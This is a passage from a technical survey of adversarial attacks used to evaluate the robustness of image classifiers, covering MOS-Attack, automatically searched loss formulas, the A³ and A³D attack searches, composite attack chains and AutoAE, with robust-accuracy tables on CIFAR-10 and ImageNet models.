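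Guo and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, MOS-Attack, in 2025. It works on K altered copies of the image at once and uses m losses, normally with K smaller than m. For each loss, it takes the highest value among the copies, and it then tries to raise the lowest of these m values. Only one copy therefore has to score high on each loss. If K is 1, the same copy has to score high on every loss, whereas if K equals m, each loss can have its own copy.

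The maximum and minimum would make the attack jump between losses and copies, so MOS-Attack replaces them with smooth versions:

g = −μ log Σ_i [ 1 / Σ_k exp(f_i(k)/μ) ]

Here f_i(k) is the value of loss i on copy k, and μ controls the smoothing. Suppose μ = 1, loss A is 2 on the first copy and 1 on the second, and loss B is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Loss B is lower overall, and it is higher on the second copy than on the first, so the pair of loss B and the second copy gets 53% of the total weight. The other three pairs share the rest. APGD then updates all the copies and keeps each within the perturbation budget.

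The method's result depends on the scale of each loss, although Guo and colleagues describe it as parameter-free. The running example has a cross-entropy of 0.05, a margin loss of −3 and a DLR loss of −0.43. With one copy and μ = 1, the margin loss gets 89% of the weight because its value is the lowest. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would change these weights.

The full version, MOS-8, uses cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy that also rewards a high rival probability, and four losses from an automatic search. To see which losses work together, Guo and colleagues ran it with eight copies. A second optimization selected the fewest copies that kept the highest value of each loss nearly unchanged. For each selected copy, they then recorded the losses on which it reached at least 75% of the highest value after rescaling.

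The selected copies served all eight losses in 61.3% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet, so the losses seldom conflict. Among the remaining copies, the most common patterns separated two of the searched losses from the other six losses. Guo and colleagues built a smaller attack, MOS-3*, from three searched losses, one from the pair and two from the larger group. They compared it with MOS-3, which combines cross-entropy, margin and DLR. The table gives robust accuracies for 50 steps and one copy.

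| Model | APGD-CE | MOS-3 | MOS-3* | MOS-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first WideResNet-70-16 | 68.57% | 68.81% | 66.49% | 66.67% |
| CIFAR-10, second WideResNet-70-16 | 68.11% | 68.37% | 66.09% | 66.28% |
| CIFAR-10, third WideResNet-70-16 | 69.55% | 69.77% | 66.97% | 67.21% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 40.98% | 41.18% | 39.14% | 39.24% |

Combining the three standard losses in this way was slightly worse than using cross-entropy alone, so the gains must depend on the searched losses. The experiment doesn't show that the searched losses complement each other, because they may just be stronger than the standard ones. When Guo and colleagues ran APGD separately with each of the eight losses, a searched loss was the best on all 17 models.

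### What the gains cost

MOS-8 with five copies lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points more than five restarts of APGD-CE on 12 CIFAR-10 models, and by 2.0 to 3.8 points more on five ImageNet models. Even with one copy and 50 steps, it was stronger on all 17 models than five 100-step runs of ACG with the margin loss, which use ten times as many steps in total.

The advantage disappears against a set of eight APGD runs, one for each loss. MOS-8 with five copies was within 0.2 points of this set on every model and used about five eighths of the computation. On CIFAR-10, a union of 40 runs, with five restarts for each loss, was at most 0.76 points stronger than MOS-8 with a single copy.

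Guo and colleagues didn't compare MOS-8 with an attack that switches losses, but Antoniou and colleagues tested five of the same models and got closely matching results with cross-entropy. The table compares robust accuracies on those models.

| Model | Cross-entropy then DLR, 100 steps | MOS-8, one copy, 50 steps | MOS-8, five copies, 50 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with extra training data | 57.74% | 57.97% | 57.77% |
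| CIFAR-10, another ResNet-18 | 56.05% | 56.21% | 55.82% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 25.62% | 25.76% | 25.48% |
| ImageNet, first ResNet-50 | 35.26% | 35.50% | 35.06% |
| ImageNet, second ResNet-50 | 29.94% | 30.14% | 30.08% |

Neither attack is clearly stronger, although MOS-8 with five copies needs 250 gradients per image and the switching attack needs only 100. The switching attack uses a fixed step size and just two standard losses. With one copy, MOS-8 is 0.14 to 0.24 points weaker than the switching attack but needs half as many gradients. A fair test would give both attacks the same optimizer and the same number of gradients, and would include a switch from cross-entropy to one of the losses found by search.

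## Can an automatic search find a better loss?

An automatic search can find a better loss for adversarially trained models. On seven models not used in the search, one search's formulas left robust accuracy 0.8 to 2.3 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. On more unusual defenses, searches over whole attacks have lowered accuracy by up to 50 points, but much of that drop came from longer runs or removing part of the network.

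A search needs a set of possible formulas, a score that ranks them and a method for choosing which ones to try next. Researchers also have to keep some models out of the search, because a formula might work only because of a quirk in the models used to find it.

### A score that doesn't require the true robustness

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, start from the adversarial risk, which is 1 minus the true robust accuracy. A real attack can measure too low a risk for two reasons. The image with the highest surrogate loss may be one that the model classifies correctly, and the optimizer may not find that image anyway. The error is

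error = true risk − measured risk

Nobody knows the true risk, but it is constant for a given model, set of images and budget. The loss with the smallest error is therefore the one with the highest measured risk, so the search can score each formula by how many images the model misclassifies under attack. A formula also scores badly if PGD can't maximize it, however well its maximum matches that of the 0-1 loss.

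### Breeding formulas

The search represents each loss as a tree whose inputs are the logits, a label vector (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), and the constants 0 and 1. Twelve operations combine them: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, reciprocal, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum and softmax. Cross-entropy, for example, takes the softmax of the logits, then the logarithm, multiplies by the label vector, negates the result and sums over the classes.

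The search uses genetic programming. It starts with 100 random formulas, each represented as a tree, and scores each one with ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images. Formulas that produce invalid numbers score 0. To choose parents, the search repeatedly draws three trees and keeps the best. It then swaps branches between some parents, alters others at random, and repeats the process for 50 generations.

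Xia and colleagues ran 15 searches on each of six CIFAR-10 models. Of the 90 searches, 65 found a loss that beat the best hand-designed one, so a single search has a fair chance of finding no improvement. Across ten models, the best losses found by search lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-designed loss did.

### The five formulas

Xia and colleagues simplified the best results into five formulas. In the table, z is the list of logits, p is softmax(z) and e is the label vector. Each formula works on all classes at once, and the attack maximizes the sum of the results.

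| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| BS1 | exp(10p / max p) |
| BS2 | exp(−max softmax(z + 2 softmax(5z))) |
| BS3 | softmax(−softmax(2z · exp(z))) · (softmax(2z) + 2e) |
| BS4 | (softmax(softmax(2z) + z − e) − e)² |
| BS5 | exp(−1 − max softmax(z + exp(1 + softmax(z + exp(z))))) |

In BS5, the −1 and the outer exponential have no effect on PGD, because the −1 only multiplies the loss by a constant and the exponential doesn't change the signs of the gradient. PGD with BS5 therefore lowers the highest probability in a softmax of adjusted logits.

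BS1, BS2 and BS5 don't contain the label, so they stay the same if the true class and the runner-up swap logits, even though the prediction changes from right to wrong. They can still work because the attack starts from a correctly classified image, where the true class has the highest logit.

This makes it hard to accept one of Xia and colleagues' explanations, that the searched losses agree better with the 0-1 loss. They base it on plots of BS3 and BS5 around a few images, and they note that BS5 resembles the 0-1 loss only where it rises from the original image. Their other explanation, that the searched losses are easier for PGD to climb, doesn't have this problem.

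### What BS1 does

BS1 is the easiest formula to analyze, because p_i / max p equals exp(z_i − max z). For a correctly classified image, let r_i = exp(z_i − z_y), which is close to 0 for a distant rival and 1 for a rival tied with the true class. The gradient is then

∇BS1 = 10 Σ r_i exp(10 r_i) ∇(z_i − z_y), with the sum over all rivals i

Cross-entropy gives each rival a weight proportional to r_i. BS1 multiplies that weight by exp(10 r_i), which grows from 1 for a rival far behind the true class to about 22,000 for one tied with it. The table shows the rival weights, scaled to sum to 1, as two rivals approach the true class while staying 0.5 apart.

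| Logits (true class first) | Cross-entropy | BS1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 4.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 8, 7, 6.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 8, 7.9, 7.4 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

BS1 therefore starts out much like cross-entropy and ends much like the margin loss. Attacks that switch from cross-entropy to the margin loss partway through follow a fixed schedule, whereas BS1 makes this change separately for each image, depending on how close the nearest rival class is. The search had no information about such schedules, so its result is further evidence that this order works.

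Once a wrong class has the highest logit, BS1 treats the true class like any other competing class and pushes its logit back up. The attack may then cross the decision boundary repeatedly, so the tester has to save the first misclassified image.

### Results on new models

Xia and colleagues tested the five formulas on seven other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The table gives robust accuracies for four of these models under 100 steps of APGD with a budget of 8/255.

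| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | BS1 | BS5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.77% | 52.34% | 53.11% | 50.65% | 50.12% |
| Extra unlabeled images | 61.85% | 60.64% | 60.87% | 59.98% | 59.80% |
| MART | 61.74% | 58.12% | 58.95% | 57.35% | 57.31% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.91% | 45.95% | 47.15% | 44.09% | 43.62% |

The full test ran five formulas on seven models at three budgets, with both PGD and APGD, giving 210 results. The formulas did worse than the best hand-designed loss in only three of these, all on the same model at the largest budget, 12/255. The search used ten attack steps, and the formulas remained effective at 100. Guo and colleagues later reused four of them in MOS-Attack.

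This comparison left out the strongest alternative because its hand-designed losses were all untargeted. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) partly fills this gap by listing AutoAttack results for two of the seven models. The best searched loss reduced their accuracy to 59.80% and 57.23%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 59.53% and 56.29%. On one of the models used in the search, the figures were 56.32% and 56.17%. A single untargeted loss thus came within a percentage point of AutoAttack, which also makes nine targeted runs, but AutoAttack was slightly stronger each time.

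### Searching over whole attacks

Other searches choose the loss together with the attack algorithm and its settings. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A³, a tool that designs an attack for each defense. Its options include five basic losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, the negative of the true-class score, and a loss that compares the logits with those of another image. Most can use either logits or probabilities, and each can be untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the two, giving 27 combinations.

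A³ first looks for layers that it can remove or replace to get better gradients. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, each chosen for the images that the earlier ones failed on. For each place in the sequence it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.

On 10 of 24 defenses, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. The cause of this improvement varied between defenses.

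| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | What A³ changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading adversarially trained models | 57.14% to 62.80% | Within 0.08 points of AutoAttack | Variants of APGD |
| Training that makes the model unsure about adversarial images, with a detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | Losses and settings |
| The same, with eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | More attacks as well |
| JEM with added layers that hide gradients | 15.27% | 5.24% | Removed a layer |
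| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | Little gain |
| The same, with 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% | More time |

The second row gives the strongest evidence that the choice of loss matters. A³ chose APGD with the margin between probabilities, and Square Attack with DLR. AutoAttack uses both algorithms, but with other losses. The defense in this row rejects images that the model classifies with low confidence, so an attack must make the model misclassify an image with high confidence. The probability margin keeps rising as confidence in the wrong class grows. The last two rows show how much an attack can gain from running time alone.

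When Yao and colleagues repeated the search with each attack's default loss, the search score fell by 3% on average on their first group of defenses. A³ chose cross-entropy less often than DLR or the margin loss. Yao and colleagues suggest this may be because adversarial training with cross-entropy makes models especially resistant to attacks that use it.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. A³ has had mixed results against hand-made attacks. On the defense that rejects uncertain images, it reduced accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% for the best attack by the defense's own developers. But on the detector whose PGD code lacked the sign, it reached only 3.07%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% by searching along a line between two images. A³ couldn't have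 found that method because it wasn't among the options. A language model that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack isn't limited to a fixed list of options.

### Chains of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, searched for chains of attacks, each starting from the image that the previous one produced. A genetic algorithm chose the attacks, their budgets and their numbers of steps, and favored chains that needed few gradients. Each attack had a fixed loss, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the attack's algorithm.

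The best chain for CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm was two MultiTargeted attacks followed by PGD with the margin loss. It reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 49.25% for AutoAttack, and used 800 gradients per image instead of 4,850. MultiTargeted also uses a margin loss, according to the formulas in Mao and colleagues' appendix, so this chain contains no cross-entropy, although they write that the margin loss complements the attacks based on cross-entropy. The best chain on ImageNet did end with cross-entropy.

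*A³D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) added the choice of loss to this kind of search, with seven options. Five search methods produced five different chains for the maximum norm. Four of them included the margin loss and none included DLR, but the first and last losses varied.

One chain did far better than the rest on some defenses. On adversarial interpolation training, it reduced accuracy to 36.6%, while the other four chains left it at 63.0% to 68.4%. The best chain used MultiTargeted attacks for 37 of its 56 steps, first with the margin loss and then with cross-entropy. Targeted APGD had already reduced this defense's accuracy to about 37.5%, so targeting specific classes probably explains most of the gain. Sun and colleagues used only 500 test images, so the smaller differences between chains, often a point or less, are weak evidence that one chain is better than another.

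### AutoAE and improvement per step

AutoAE, the method of Liu, Peng and Tang, builds a set of attacks that run separately. In each round, it adds the attack and step count that break the most additional images per step. Suppose one attack breaks 40% of the images in 100 steps and another breaks 45% in 150 steps. AutoAE picks the first, which gains 0.4 percentage points per step instead of 0.3. The next round counts only the images that the first attack failed to break. AutoAE stops when no attack breaks any more images or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

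This rule guarantees that the set's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate possible with the same candidates and number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an attack can't add more successes to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. If the best possible set broke 50% of the images, AutoAE might still break only 32%. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build the set.

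Liu and colleagues built one set for the maximum norm and one for the Euclidean norm, using two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. They tested the sets unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. AutoAE lowered robust accuracy below the best known result on 29 of them, but by less than 0.1 points on 22 of those. The larger improvements were on all five ImageNet models (0.18 to 1.44 points), one model under the Euclidean norm (3.28 points) and GAIRAT (0.46 points).

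Both sets contain APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and MultiTargeted. The two versions of APGD differ only in their loss, so whichever AutoAE added second must have fooled the classifier on images where the first had failed. Counting those images would require a test that leaves one version out.

Liu and colleagues also built a set of attacks specifically for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model and report 46.3% robust accuracy, against 66.53% with their general set. The lower figure seems more likely to be an experimental error than a real result. If it were right, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples for about a fifth of the test images, yet the specific set consists of familiar attacks (MultiTargeted, APGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, and FAB).

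### Overfitting and cost

Overfitting does less harm in a loss search than in most of machine learning. Every adversarial image the search finds is a real error by the model, even if the search tried thousands of attacks on the same test images. Overfitting becomes a problem when a tester reuses the loss on a different kind of model, where it may work less well.

The five searched formulas may fail on models with large logits, because Xia and colleagues searched and tested only on adversarially trained models, which usually have small logits. BS1's gradient underflows to zero at a logit gap of about 103, just as cross-entropy's does. BS3 and BS5 contain exp(z), which overflows single precision once a logit exceeds about 88.7. All three would probably fail on the model that Atzmon and colleagues trained, which has logit gaps in the thousands. Including a model like that in the search would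 have penalized such formulas.

These failures are harder to predict when nobody understands the formula. BS1 has a simple gradient, but BS3 nests three softmaxes and an exponential, and its good results on seven similar models are weak evidence of how it would perform on a model that works differently.

How much computation a search adds to each test depends on how often testers can reuse the result. One loss search scores about 5,000 formulas with ten steps on 1,000 images, which takes up to 50 million gradients. That is up to 50 times as many as a 100-step attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but later users of the formula don't have to repeat the search. Mao and colleagues needed three GPU-days to find a chain, and searching for a new chain for each defense lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points more than reusing the first one. A³ has to search again for every defense. On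 one of the leading adversarially trained models, its attack ran in 226 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, but finding that attack took 761 minutes.
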